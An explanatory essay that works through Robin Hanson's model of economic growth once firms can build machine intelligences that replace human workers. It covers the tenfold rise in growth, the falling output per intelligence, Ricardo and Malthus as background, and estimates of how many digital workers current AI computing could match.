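# Economic growth with a fast-growing population of machine intelligences

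## What a growth model is and how machine intelligences enter it

A growth model is a small set of equations that describes how an economy's output changes as its workforce, equipment and technology change. Most descend from one that Robert Solow and Trevor Swan published independently in 1956. Economists use them mainly to explain why rich countries grow by a few percent a year, but the economist Robin Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), used the same equations to study what happens to growth and incomes once firms can replace human workers with machines and build as many of those machines as they want.

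We call such a machine a machine intelligence and count it in units of one worker's labour, so a machine that does the work of three people counts as three. Human workers and machine intelligences together make up the intelligence population. In Hanson's model, total output rises very fast while output per intelligence falls steeply. An invented example shows how both can happen at once. A hundred people produce 100 units of output a year. Firms then start building machine intelligences so fast that the intelligence population quadruples every year, while output only doubles, so output per intelligence halves each year.

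| Year | Total output | Intelligence population | Output per intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 1 | 200 | 400 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 400 | 1,600 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 800 | 6,400 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 3,200 | 102,400 | 0.031 |

After five years the economy produces 32 times as much, and output per intelligence has fallen to 1/32 of its old level. The people need not be poor, however. If the original hundred people receive a tenth of all output, each gets 3.2 units, up from one at the start. Output per intelligence has fallen because machines now make up nearly the whole population.

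Whether anyone would keep building machine workers that add so little depends on how much an extra worker adds to output and how much it costs to make.

### Production and pay

A production function gives the output that an economy gets from each combination of inputs. The commonest kind, the Cobb-Douglas function, multiplies the inputs together after raising each to a power:

Y = A × L^α × K^β

Y is output per year, L is labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, and A is the general level of technology. The exponents α and β measure how strongly output responds to labour and capital, so 1% more labour raises output by about α percent. If α = 2/3 and β = 1/3, doubling the workforce alone multiplies output by 2^(2/3), or about 1.59. Output per worker falls by 21% because each worker has half as much capital.

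The marginal product of labour is the extra output from one more worker. In a competitive market it is also the wage, because a firm that pays less will lose its workers to a rival, as Trammell and Korinek (2020) explain in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*. For the Cobb-Douglas function it equals αY/L, a constant fraction of average output per worker. If α is two-thirds and 30 workers produce 90 units, average output is 3 and the wage is 2. Total wages are then 60, two-thirds of output, so α is also labour's share of income. Under other production functions, wages and average output need not move together. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) stress in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* that automation can raise the average product of labour while lowering the marginal product, which cannot happen under a Cobb-Douglas function with constant exponents.

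Returns to scale describe how output changes when all the inputs that investment or population growth can increase grow in the same proportion. If the exponents of these inputs sum to one, doubling the inputs doubles output, and returns are constant. Trammell and Korinek defend this assumption by arguing that a second earth, with all its labour and capital, would presumably double output. But land is a fixed factor that investment cannot increase. If the exponents of the other inputs sum to 0.9, doubling those inputs multiplies output by only 2^0.9, or about 1.87. Hanson assumes diminishing returns of this kind.

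The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input replaces another. It is the percentage by which the quantity bought of an input rises, relative to other inputs, when its relative price falls by 1%. For the Cobb-Douglas function it is exactly one. Below one, the scarcer input holds output back; bicycle frames and wheels, which are useless apart, have an elasticity of zero. Perfect substitutes lie at the opposite extreme, and that is where machine intelligences enter. Hanson writes labour as a sum,

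L = H + U

where H is human labour and U is the labour of machines able to replace it. One unit of U does exactly what one unit of H does. Ordinary computers, which help workers without replacing them, form a separate input with its own exponent, γ, so having more of them makes each worker more valuable.

### Steady growth

If output grows at a continuous rate g, then after t years it is e^(gt) times its starting level. It doubles in about 0.693/g years, which is 35 years at 2% and ten years at 7%. The same formula gives the time a falling price takes to halve. If the machine price, the cost in units of output of making one machine, halves every two years, it falls at a continuous rate d of 34.7% a year, which makes each year's price 29% lower than the last.

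Continuous rates make the arithmetic easy. When quantities multiply, their growth rates add; when one quantity divides another, the rates subtract; and an exponent becomes a multiplier. In the invented economy output grows at 69% a year and the intelligence population at 139%, so output per intelligence shrinks at 69%. The Cobb-Douglas function turns into a plain sum:

growth of Y = gA + α × (growth of L) + β × (growth of K)

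where gA is the growth rate of general technology.

In the Solow-Swan model people save a constant share of output and turn it into capital. Where capital is scarce it grows faster than output. Each addition then yields less than the one before, and capital growth slows until capital and output grow at the same constant rate, which economists call steady growth. Setting the two rates equal, and letting labour grow at the rate n of the human population, gives

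growth of Y = (gA + αn) / (1 − β)

With the exponents above and with gA and n both at 1%, output grows by 2.5% a year and output per person by 1.5%. The saving rate does not appear in the formula. A country that saves more ends up richer but grows no faster in the long run, because investment can add equipment but not workers.

The formula also doesn't explain where gA comes from. Technology is exogenous if it improves at a rate set outside the model. In an endogenous model, the rate depends on something inside the economy, such as production experience or the number of researchers, and a constant research staff can keep technology growing at a constant rate. Semi-endogenous models add that discoveries become harder as knowledge advances, so a constant staff achieves ever smaller percentage gains, and steady growth requires ever more researchers. Trammell and Korinek think the historical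 record favours semi-endogenous models, because the number of researchers has grown enormously while productivity growth has stayed roughly constant or even declined.

### Malthus and Ricardo

Solow and Swan took population growth as given. Thomas Malthus, in *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798), thought it depended on income. He observed that the population of the United States, where food was plentiful, had doubled in 25 years. He supposed that British farms could at best increase their output by its present amount every 25 years. At these rates, seven million people with enough to eat would become 112 million after a century, but there would be food for only 35 million.

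In Malthus's account, hardship stops population growth before so wide a gap can open. When there are more labourers than jobs, wages fall and food prices rise, so people put off marriage and the population stops growing. Meanwhile, cheap labour encourages farmers to hire more workers and farm new land, until the food supply catches up and the population grows again. Better farming therefore leads to a larger population that is about as poor as before.

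*From Malthusian Disequilibrium to the Post-Malthusian Era*, a study of Germany between 1730 and 1870, sets out the Malthusian argument in three relations: wages fall as population rises, births rise as wages rise, and deaths fall as wages rise. Wages fall as population rises because land is fixed. If labour and land each have an exponent of one half in the production function, doubling the population cuts the wage by 29%.

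In 1819, as Acemoglu and Johnson recount, David Ricardo told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. The history of cotton spinning seemed to support him, since cheap machine-spun yarn had created a boom in handloom weaving. Then power looms spread, and handloom weavers' real wages fell by more than half between 1806 and 1820. In 1821 Ricardo withdrew his earlier opinion in a new chapter in the third edition of his main work.

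In that chapter of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, Ricardo gives the example of a capitalist with £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 pays wages. Each year the workers produce food and necessaries worth £15,000, which restores the wage fund and leaves a profit of £2,000. One year the capitalist has half the workers build a machine worth £7,500, while the other half produce £7,500 of necessaries. After taking the usual £2,000, the capitalist still has £20,000 of capital, but only £5,500 of it can pay wages. Profit is unchanged, but demand for labour has fallen by more than half.

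Ricardo expected cheaper goods to encourage saving, and the savings to re-employ some or all of the displaced workers. He also warned that capital would go abroad if it was denied the use of machines, so he did not conclude that countries should resist machinery. In *Ricardo on Machinery*, Freni and Salvadori (2016) find that his figures hold only under strong assumptions, such as that the machine suits one grade of land and not the poorest land in use. In their reconstruction, total employment can even rise if landlords spend enough of their extra rent on goods made by labour alone. They regard the assumptions as a way of isolating the effect, not as evidence that it is rare.

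Another case in the same chapter is closer to machine intelligence. A farmer who employs a hundred men finds that the food supporting fifty of them would yield more if he fed it to horses, so he replaces those men with horses. A horse does a labourer's work and lives off the same land, so the men are worse off unless output rises enough to support both.

Paul Samuelson formally proved the argument in *Mathematical Vindication of Ricardo on Machinery* (1988), using robots in one example. He combined it with Malthus's population mechanism, in which the supply of labour adjusts until wages return to subsistence. An invention can then raise the income of landowners and capitalists while the population shrinks and total wages fall by more than that gain, so total output falls. Samuelson's robots are a counterexample to the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell's claim that an invention worth adopting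 cannot reduce total output.

There is also a good argument that automation raises wages. Digitopoly's *An old result on automation and wages* (2019) traces it to a 1965 book by Herbert Simon, and Francesco Caselli and Alan Manning later proved a more general version. Suppose a unit of output takes 0.5 units of labour and 0.4 of capital, and the interest rate is 5%. Capital with interest costs 0.42, which leaves 0.58 for labour, a wage of 1.16 per unit. A new method that needs only 0.4 units of labour raises the wage to 1.45. Competition passes the whole gain to workers because saving can supply more capital at the same interest rate, while the supply of labour is fixed. Simon allowed one exception, an invention that needs so much capital that it drives interest rates sharply up.

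The argument is sound, but only if labour is the one scarce input. Land was also scarce in Ricardo's economy. A machine intelligence is both capital and labour, so saving can now add workers as well as capital.

This is why both old arguments apply again once firms can manufacture workers. Human populations take decades to double, and in rich countries they have long grown more slowly than output, so incomes escaped Malthus's trap. Factories can add machine intelligences without that delay. Investors keep ordering more as long as each one earns more than it costs to build and finance, and stop only when the extra workers have driven pay down to that cost. Manufacturing cost then plays the role of the subsistence wage, but it keeps falling as computing improves. Ricardo's worry returns because people and machines sell the same service in the same market, so a person cannot charge more than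 the machine for long.

### Hanson's paper and its rivals

On 30 September 1998, Hanson announced a first draft, *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, on an internet mailing list. Its abstract already gave both main results, that growth would be at least ten times faster and that consumption per intelligence would fall as fast as computer prices. The 2001 paper opens with Ricardo and Samuelson and ends by suggesting that Malthusian and Ricardian analysis may apply again. Hanson kept technology exogenous and returns diminishing so that readers could not blame the dramatic results on peculiar features of the model.

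Other economists have since changed those assumptions, and the later version of *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) surveys much of their work. When technology advances in response to production or automated research, growth may keep accelerating instead of settling at a new steady rate. If investment can copy every input, machines that build machines can sustain rapid growth even without advances in technology. A fixed supply of land or energy slows growth, and could eventually halt it if nothing can replace that resource. Models with weak links give the most cautious forecasts, because the tasks that machines cannot do limit the pace of the rest. Other economists focus less on the growth rate than on whether people lose ground when machines compete with them for scarce resources.

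## Hanson's model and its tenfold rise in growth

Hanson's simplest model changes the Solow-Swan model in two ways. First, computers are a separate kind of capital, because their price falls much faster than other prices. Second, some computers can do a human worker's job. Growth speeds up because of how investors respond as those computers get cheaper.

### The equations

Output comes from labour, ordinary capital and computers:

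Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

M is the stock of ordinary computers, and K is everything else that people can invest in, such as factories, roads, improvements to land, and education. Hanson counts software in M if it gets cheaper as fast as hardware does, and in K otherwise. Labour is again L = H + U, where H is human workers and U is machine intelligences.

People either consume output or invest it:

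Y = C + (increase in K) + P × (increase in M + increase in U)

C is consumption and P is the machine price. One unit of output makes one unit of ordinary capital, but a computer costs P units. If P is 50, 100 units of output can become 100 units of factories, two ordinary computers or two machine workers. Ordinary computers and machine workers cost the same, so an investor who buys a computer only has to decide which kind of work it should do.

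Three rates come from outside the model. General technology grows at gA, the human population grows at n, and the machine price falls at d. Fertility does not respond to income, and people work a fixed share of their hours.

The exponents sum to less than one, and to 0.77 in Hanson's main example. Hanson needs these diminishing returns to get steady growth, because nothing else in the model stops growth from accelerating for ever once investors can add workers as well as equipment. If labour, capital and computers each earn their marginal product, they receive only 77% of output in that example, which leaves the rest unexplained. Hanson therefore treats the exponents as lower bounds on each input's share of income. Trammell and Korinek's version of the model gives the remainder to landowners.

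Finally, the interest rate is constant whenever output grows at a constant rate. This is true, for example, if every investor consumes a fixed fraction of total output and values each extra 1% of consumption equally, whether rich or poor. The interest rate then equals the investors' impatience plus the growth rate. If impatience is 2% a year, interest is about 6% in an economy growing at 4%, and 47% in one growing at 45%. Hanson's later article for a general audience, *Economics Of The Singularity* in IEEE Spectrum, also predicts that interest rates would rise with growth.

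### What a computer has to earn

Investors move their money until every kind of capital earns the same return. Suppose someone gives up one unit of consumption to build a unit of ordinary capital, uses it for a while and then turns it back into consumption. Capital does not wear out in this model, so the investor gets the whole unit back and gives up only the interest it would have earned elsewhere. The marginal product of ordinary capital must therefore equal the interest rate, r.

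A computer loses value while the investor holds it. Over a short time Δt, an investor who pays P forgoes interest of r × P × Δt and loses d × P × Δt as the price falls. The computer's earnings have to cover both:

(marginal product of a computer) × Δt = r × P × Δt + d × P × Δt

Dividing by Δt gives the investors' condition:

marginal product of a computer = P × (r + d)

Suppose a computer costs 100, interest is 6%, and prices halve every two years, so d is 34.7%. In the first month the owner loses about 2.9 as the price falls and 0.5 in interest. The computer must earn 3.4 that month, or 41 at a yearly rate, whereas a building that costs 100 has to earn only 6. When prices are falling this fast, a buyer who does not need the computer yet is better off waiting.

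This is a standard condition in the theory of business investment. *The Hall-Jorgenson Model of Investment*, an exposition of a 1967 paper by Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson, derives it by comparing keeping money in the bank with buying a machine, renting it out and reselling it. That version adds depreciation to the other two costs. If computers also wore out at 20% a year, the computer in the example would have to earn 61.

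### When machine workers become worth building

A machine worker costs as much as an ordinary computer and loses value as fast, so it too must earn P × (r + d). Before any exist, the wage is αY/H. While that wage is below P × (r + d), an investor earns more from an ordinary computer, and nobody builds machine workers even if engineers know how. Machine workers therefore appear in the model once P is low enough for the wage to cover P × (r + d), rather than on a set date of invention.

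In Hanson's main example, wages rise with output per person by 2.8% a year while the price of machines falls by 34.7% a year, so the gap between them closes at 37.5% a year. At that rate, a machine worker that would have to earn a thousand times the human wage to be worth building today would become worth building in about 18 years.

Most of that comes from falling machine prices, but rising wages would be enough on their own. In the 2025 revision of their survey, Trammell and Korinek show that firms eventually build robots able to do all work even if robots never get cheaper. If wages rose 2.8% a year and machine prices stayed constant, the thousandfold gap would close in about 250 years.

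Once machine workers do pay, investors buy both kinds of machine. If machine workers earned more than ordinary computers, all new money would go into machine workers. Labour would become more plentiful and its marginal product would fall, until the two earned the same:

αY/L = γY/M = P × (r + d)

With α = 0.25 and γ = 0.02, the economy then has 12.5 units of labour for each ordinary computer. Human workers earn the same as machine workers because they do the same work, so from then on all wages fall with the price of machines.

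The argument requires only that whoever pays for a machine gets the money back from what it earns. The investor can own the machine, or the machine can own itself and pay off a debt. A reader of the first draft objected that the argument assumed slavery, and Hanson (1998) replied in *Re: Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* that the results were the same with or without slavery.

### The two growth rates

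In growth rates, the production function becomes

growth of Y = gA + α × (growth of L) + β × (growth of K) + γ × (growth of M)

If output grows steadily at rate g, capital must grow at the same rate, because the marginal product of ordinary capital, βY/K, equals a constant interest rate. The marginal product of computers, γY/M, falls at rate d because the price of machines falls at that rate. The number of computers must therefore grow faster than output, at g + d.

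Before investors build machine workers, labour grows only as fast as the human population. Putting in the three rates gives

g = gA + αn + βg + γ(g + d)

and collecting the terms in g gives the growth rate before machine intelligence:

**g = (gA + αn + γd) / (1 − β − γ)**

Afterwards the pay of labour also falls at rate d, so labour also grows at g + d:

g = gA + α(g + d) + βg + γ(g + d)

which gives the growth rate with machine intelligence:

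**g = (gA + (α + γ)d) / (1 − α − β − γ)**

The labour exponent α now multiplies the rapid fall in machine prices instead of slow population growth. Human population growth no longer affects the growth rate, because investors add machine labour until the pay for labour falls to P × (r + d). If there is one more human worker, they build one fewer machine.

α also now appears in the denominator, which measures feedback from output to investment. Suppose that better technology raises output by 1%, and that β + γ is 0.52. The extra output pays for more capital and computers, which add another 0.52%. That in turn pays for investment that adds 0.27%, and so on, until the total reaches 1/0.48, or 2.08%. Once extra output can also pay for more workers, each round adds 77% of the one before, and the total reaches 1/0.23, or 4.35%.

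Like the saving rate in the Solow-Swan model, the interest rate affects the size of the economy but not its long-run growth.

### Hanson's numbers

Hanson's main example uses α = 0.25, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.02. The human population grows 1.5% a year, general technology grows 1% a year, and machine prices halve every two years. The table splits each growth rate into its numerator and the feedback that multiplies it.

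| | Before machine intelligence | With machine intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| General technology | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| Human population growth | 0.38% | none |
| Falling machine prices | 0.69% | 9.36% |
| Sum | 2.07% | 10.36% |
| Feedback multiplier | 2.08 | 4.35 |
| Growth rate | 4.3% | 45% |
| Doubling time | 16 years | 18 months |

The numerator rises fivefold and the multiplier roughly doubles, so growth rises about tenfold. These are continuous rates, so an economy growing at 45% is 57% larger after a year.

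Before the switch, falling computer prices already account for 0.69 of the 1.69 points that come from technology of either kind, which matches Hanson's figure of about 40%. Afterwards they account for nine-tenths of the numerator, because the input that is getting cheaper then has an exponent of 0.27 instead of 0.02.

The next table keeps everything else in the example the same and changes only how fast machine prices fall.

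| Machine prices halve every | Growth before | Growth after |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 4.3% | 45% |
| 4 years | 3.6% | 25% |
| 10 years | 3.2% | 12% |
| Never | 2.9% | 4.3% |

If machines could replace every worker but never got cheaper, growth would rise by only half. The tenfold rise also requires the price of machines to keep falling by 29% a year.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, describe Hanson's new growth rate as about the rate at which computing capacity improves. This fits the main example only because of the exponents Hanson chose. With those exponents, machine prices falling at rate d add d × 0.27/0.23, or about 1.17d, to growth. Other exponents can make that multiple much larger or smaller.

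Growth still jumps if computers aren't treated separately from other capital. In Trammell and Korinek's simplified version, people can use any capital either as equipment or as robots, and all capital becomes more productive at one rate. Suppose the exponents are 0.3 for equipment, 0.6 for labour and 0.1 for land. Before robots are worth using, output grows at 0.3/0.7, or 0.43 times that rate; afterwards it grows at 0.9/0.1, or nine times the rate. If technology improves equipment but not robots, output later grows at three times the rate, which is still about seven times as fast as before.

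### Raising the exponents by 20%

Hanson then raises all three exponents by a fifth, to α = 0.3, β = 0.6 and γ = 0.024. This alone would lift growth before machine intelligence to 6.1%, so Hanson lowers gA to keep the familiar rate. Solving the first formula for 4.3% growth gives a gA of about 0.34%. (Hanson's text gives 4.4% at this point, which makes almost no difference.) Growth with machine intelligence is then

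g = (0.0034 + 0.324 × 0.347) / (1 − 0.924) = 0.116 / 0.076 = 152%

Output doubles every five and a half months, although general technology improves only a third as fast as before. The numerator of the growth rate has hardly changed, rising from 10.4% to 11.6%, but the denominator has fallen from 0.23 to 0.076, which triples the feedback multiplier to about 13.

Small changes to the exponents therefore have large effects once they sum to nearly one, so evidence about their true size is important. Hanson's α of 0.25 is well below the share of income that goes to wages, about two-thirds, because he counts education as capital. In *A Contribution to the Empirics of Economic Growth*, Mankiw, Romer and Weil (1990) estimated how much of labour income is a return on education and skill. The US minimum wage, roughly the pay for unskilled work, had averaged 30–50% of the average manufacturing wage,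 so they concluded that skill earned 50–70% of labour income, or between a third and a half of all income. Physical capital earned another third, which leaves between a sixth and a third for unskilled labour.

Hanson's α lies in the middle of that range, but the β of 0.5 in his main example is well below the two-thirds or more that Mankiw and colleagues give for physical capital and skill together, and even the raised value of 0.6 is below it. Their figures therefore support the faster of Hanson's two cases. They do not show how close the sum of the exponents is to one, because Mankiw and colleagues assumed that it is exactly one and left out land.

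### How conservative the estimate is

Hanson calls the estimate conservative for two main reasons. First, technology in the model improves no faster when the economy grows faster, even though people would be making and using far more computers. In the *IEEE Spectrum* article, Hanson counts faster innovation as a third cause of rapid growth, besides quickly made workers and falling computing costs, but the model omits it. Second, the model has strongly diminishing returns, while many growth models have constant or increasing returns.

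A reader of the first draft suggested letting technology respond to the economy. Hanson replied on 5 October 1998 that such models give more varied growth rates and that economists agree less about how to build them. Two days later he described the fixed rate of technological progress as a way to get "more of a lower bound on growth rates" rather than the most realistic model.

The model's growth estimate is a lower bound only if machines can do all human work and keep getting cheaper at the assumed rate. If prices halved every ten years instead of every two, the model would give a growth rate of 12%. The model also leaves out politics. In the reply about slavery, Hanson accepted that governments might well intervene, but wanted first to work out what would happen if they did not.

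Hanson uses history to argue that 45% growth is not absurd. According to estimates in IEEE Spectrum, the human population doubled about every 250,000 years among hunter-gatherers and every 900 years among farmers, and output in the industrial economy doubles about every 15 years. Growth therefore sped up about 250-fold and then 60-fold, so a tenfold rise would be modest by comparison. These two accelerations are good evidence that growth rates can change greatly, but weak evidence about what would cause the next change or when it would happen.

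In a separate projection from 1998, which the paper cites, Hanson extended past growth trends and got a median date of around 2025 for the economy to start doubling every one to two years. He called this projection highly uncertain. In October 2026 the International Monetary Fund forecast world growth of 3.1% for the year, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026), a rate at which output takes more than 20 years to double. This counts against the projection but not against the growth model, which gives no date.

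Some of the model's simplifications make machine intelligence look more powerful than it would be. The easiest to check is the absence of depreciation. If machines wear out at a constant rate δ, they must earn P × (r + d + δ). These required earnings still fall at rate d, so both growth formulas stay the same. But output is lower because owners must keep replacing machines, and machine workers become profitable later, by about a year with δ at 20% and the other numbers from the main example.

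Hanson also assumes that investors can build machines instantly. A fixed delay between ordering a machine and using it would likewise leave the steady growth rate unchanged. Erdil and Besiroglu tested delays in a different model, with constant technology, constant hardware prices and exponents that sum to one. Growth in that model comes from reinvesting output in machine workers, and it exceeds 30% a year if a machine worker costs $15,000 and people save at least a fifth of output. When they spread the effect of each investment over several years, growth fell only slightly.

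Delays matter more during the transition between the two steady paths, which Hanson's formulas do not describe. With impatience at 2%, ordinary capital is worth about eight years of output on the old path and one year on the new path. In the model, owners can turn spare factories back into output and use it to make machines. Real owners can't, so output would have to grow more than sevenfold relative to the stock of factories before the economy reached the new path.

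Reed College's *Investment Notes*, a set of teaching notes on investment theory, gives further reasons to expect a slow transition. A sudden jump in the capital stock would require infinite investment. Building faster usually costs more per unit, and when a firm cannot undo an investment and its return is uncertain, waiting is often more profitable. According to the notes, economists have had trouble finding the expected link between investment and the cost of capital in ordinary data, though it shows up more clearly in years of tax reform. Investors may therefore respond to a profitable new machine much more slowly than they do in Hanson's model.

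A shortage of machines that outlasted the transition would weaken the result more than a temporary one. On the new path the number of machines doubles about every ten months, so the factories that make them must expand just as fast. If they could not, scarcity would stop the machine price from falling at rate d, and growth would drop towards the rates in the lower rows of the second table.

Hanson's last caveat is that his model leaves out new kinds of job. New jobs that only people could do would slow growth by keeping human labour scarce. Trammell and Korinek doubt that this could last, because people have a finite set of abilities, and machines that matched all of them could do the new jobs too. Their reply doesn't cover jobs that customers want a human to do.

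## Why output and consumption per machine intelligence fall

In Hanson's model, the number of workers grows faster than output once firms can build machine workers, so output per worker falls. It falls at the same rate as the price of machines, however fast other technology improves.

### From the machine price to output per intelligence

Under a Cobb-Douglas production function, pay is a constant fraction of output per worker, αY/L. While investors are building machine workers, pay must also equal P × (r + d), the amount a machine has to earn to cover interest and its own loss of value. Setting the two equal and dividing by α gives

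**Y/L = P × (r + d) / α**

L includes every human worker and every machine intelligence, so Y/L is output per intelligence. In steady growth r, d and α are constant, so only the machine price P changes on the right-hand side, and output per intelligence falls at rate d. In Hanson's main example, d is 34.7% a year, so output per intelligence halves every two years. Output grows 45% a year, so the intelligence population must grow at the sum of the two rates, about 80% a year, doubling in a little over ten months.

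Suppose the price of a machine halves overnight. A new machine now has to earn only half as much as before, but workers still earn the old wage, so building machines is very profitable. Investors keep building them until the wage has halved too. How many machines this takes depends on what else can change at the same time.

| What responds to the lower price | Output | Intelligence population | Output per intelligence |
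|---|---|---|---|
| Machine workers only | × 1.26 | × 2.52 | × 0.5 |
| Machine workers, ordinary computers and other capital | × 2.26 | × 4.51 | × 0.5 |
| All of these, plus two years of better general technology | × 2.46 | × 4.92 | × 0.5 |

In the first row, pay is proportional to L^(−0.75) because α is 0.25. Halving pay takes 2.52 times as much labour, which raises output by only 26%. In the second row, the new workers make factories and ordinary computers more valuable, so investors build more of those as well. That pushes pay back up, so they add still more machine workers. The third row shows two years of growth on the steady path.

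Investors respond in the same way to anything else that makes labour more productive, adding workers until pay is back at P × (r + d). If general technology improved by 2% a year instead of 1%, output would grow at 49% and the intelligence population at 84%. With all three exponents a fifth higher, as in Hanson's second example, output grows at 152% and the intelligence population at 187%. Output per intelligence still halves every two years in both cases, so its fall is much less sensitive to the choice of exponents than the tenfold rise in growth is.

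Output per ordinary computer also falls, even before any machine can replace a worker. It halves every two years while the number of computers grows at 39% a year. This causes no alarm because nobody counts computers as part of the population. The same calculation applies to machine intelligences, except that they are workers.

### A ten-year example

The next table shows an economy already on the new steady path. Every quantity starts at 1, and the human population grows at 1.5% a year.

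| Year | Total output | Intelligence population | Output per intelligence | Output per human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 4.9 | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 6.1 | 24 | 0.25 | 5.7 |
| 6 | 14.9 | 119 | 0.125 | 13.6 |
| 8 | 36.7 | 587 | 0.063 | 32.5 |
| 10 | 90.3 | 2,890 | 0.031 | 77.7 |

If the economy starts with a million human workers and a million machine intelligences, ten years later it has 1.16 million human workers and about 5.8 billion machines. Output per intelligence has fallen to 1/32 of its starting level, but output per human has risen almost 78-fold, because the number of people has grown by only 16%.

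Compared with the economy before machine intelligence, the rise in the interest rate partly offsets the fall in output per intelligence. With impatience at 2%, the interest rate rises from about 6% to 47%, which roughly doubles r + d, from 0.41 to 0.82. A machine of a given price then has to earn twice as much, so output per intelligence is twice what it would be at the old interest rate. This one-time doubling offsets two years of falling prices. Ten years after investors build the first machine workers, output per intelligence would be about 1/16 of its level before machine intelligence, provided the economy had reached the new path by then.

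### Output, pay and consumption

In Hanson's model, output per intelligence, pay, and consumption per intelligence all fall at the same rate, but they are different quantities linked by different assumptions.

With α at 0.25, pay for raw labour, excluding any return on education, is a quarter of output per intelligence. If each intelligence produces 8 units a year, it earns 2, and the other 6 go to the owners of capital, computers and land. Two years later, it produces 4 and earns 1.

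Pay and output per intelligence fall at the same rate because a Cobb-Douglas function keeps labour's share of income constant. Under another production function, the share could change. If it fell from 25% to 12.5% over the ten years, pay would still fall to 1/32 of its starting level, but output per intelligence would fall only to 1/16. To keep output per intelligence from falling, labour's share would have to halve every two years, and after ten years human and machine workers together would earn less than 1% of all income.

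Hanson also assumes that investors consume a constant fraction of total output. Total consumption then grows at the same rate as output, so consumption per intelligence falls at the same rate as output per intelligence.

People consume a constant fraction of output along each steady path, but the fraction is much lower on the new path. With impatience at 2%, Hanson's equations imply that people consume about 64% of output before machine intelligence and about 26% once machines make up nearly all labour. The other three-quarters then goes to investment, because capital and machines have to grow so quickly. This shift lowers consumption per intelligence during the transition, in addition to its steady fall.

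Consumption per intelligence is an average, so it doesn't show how consumption is divided between people and machines. The model doesn't determine that division either. Total consumption rises about 90-fold in the ten-year example. If people consume all of it, consumption per person rises about 78-fold. If every intelligence, human or machine, consumes an equal amount, a person's consumption falls to 1/32 of its starting level.

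A machine's pay doesn't determine how much it consumes. A machine that owned itself but had borrowed its full purchase price would need all its pay to service the debt. The division of total consumption between machines and people depends on how much upkeep machines need and how much capital people own.

### If machines stopped getting cheaper

Setting d to zero separates the effect of replacing workers from the effect of cheaper machines, though Hanson does not work out this case. In this case, growth rises only from 2.9% to 4.3% when machine workers arrive. The population of intelligences also grows at 4.3%, so output per intelligence is constant.

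Before the switch, output per worker was growing at 1.4% a year. Replacing workers with machines is enough to stop that growth, but output per intelligence falls steadily only if machines also get cheaper. Output per human grows faster than before, at 2.8% a year, because machines now account for most of the growth in the workforce.

This resembles Malthus's account of farming, in which better technology leads to a larger population that is no better off. Trammell and Korinek get the same result in a model where land is scarce and technology improves human and machine work equally. Wages in that model eventually settle at a constant level that depends on how willing people are to save.

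The next table gives the change over ten years on the new path for different rates of price decline, with everything else as in Hanson's main example.

| Machine prices halve every | Total output | Intelligence population | Output per intelligence | Output per human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | × 90 | × 2,890 | × 0.03 | × 78 |
| 4 years | × 12 | × 67 | × 0.18 | × 10 |
| 10 years | × 3.5 | × 7 | × 0.5 | × 3 |
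| Never | × 1.5 | × 1.5 | × 1 | × 1.3 |

Cheaper machines raise output per human and lower output per intelligence, so output per human rises most where output per intelligence falls furthest. A steep fall in output per intelligence therefore doesn't mean the economy is doing badly.

The result also depends on a constant interest rate. Hanson notes that wages fall with the machine price unless interest rates rise very rapidly. If machine prices halve every two years, r + d would have to double every two years to keep wages constant. Starting from 47%, the interest rate would have to reach 129% after two years and 292% after four.

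Interest rates can keep rising like this only if growth keeps speeding up, as it does in one of Trammell and Korinek's models, which has no scarce land. Wages in that model can rise even while robots get cheaper, but only if general technology improves fast enough. The required rate of improvement is the exponent of equipment multiplied by the rate at which robot prices fall. With an exponent of one-third and Hanson's price decline, that is 11.6% a year, far above the 1% in Hanson's example. Accelerating growth would therefore slow the fall in pay but probably not prevent it while machine prices fell this fast.

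### What counts as one intelligence

The intelligence population is an amount of labour, so it equals the number of people and machines only if each machine does the work of one person. Real machines can differ greatly in size, speed and ability.

Suppose that firms in the ten-year example build no new machines but make each existing one 2,890 times as large. A unit of machine labour costs 1/32 as much as it did at the start, so each enlarged machine costs about 90 times as much as the original. Output per machine also rises about 90-fold, although total output, human wages and the amount of labour are almost exactly the same as if firms had built more machines instead.

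More generally, if the labour supplied by a typical machine grows at rate s, output per machine grows at s − d. If machines doubled in capacity every two years, output per machine would stay constant. If they doubled every year, output per machine would grow at 35% a year and the number of machines at only about 10%. Hanson's result is therefore a fall in output per unit of labour, while output per machine may stay constant or rise. The result for human wages does not depend on machine capacity, because a person remains one unit however large the machines become.

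Estimates for current AI systems already depend heavily on the choice of unit. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, by the AI research group Epoch AI, estimates how many human workers OpenAI's computers could match on tasks that GPT-5 can do. It puts GPT-5's output at about 19 trillion tokens (pieces of words) a day and compares several ways to convert computing power into a number of workers.

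| Basis for comparison | What counts as one worker | Digital workers |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of the brain | 10^15 operations a second | about 100,000 |
| Tokens needed for software tasks | 0.8–8 million tokens per working day | 2.4–24 million |
| Human thinking speed | 240,000 tokens per working day | about 80 million |

The highest figure is about 800 times the lowest. Epoch AI combines the two token-based methods into a central estimate of 7 million, with a 90% range from 400,000 to around 300 million. The software comparison uses tests by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. It is the closest to Hanson's unit because it compares finished work, but it covers only software, and the same conversion rate may not hold for other work. For example, GPT-5 translates text using far fewer tokens than a person would if human thinking were counted in tokens.

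Counting 800 times too many workers would not affect the growth rate if the error stayed the same every year. A unit that changes over time is a bigger problem. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, measures the world's capacity to run AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. Capacity grew 4.6-fold when measured by the agent work the chips could do, which implies a doubling time of five and a half months. It grew 2.6-fold in raw computing power, which implies a doubling time of almost nine months. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, gives a doubling time between the two, but for total computing capacity since 2022.

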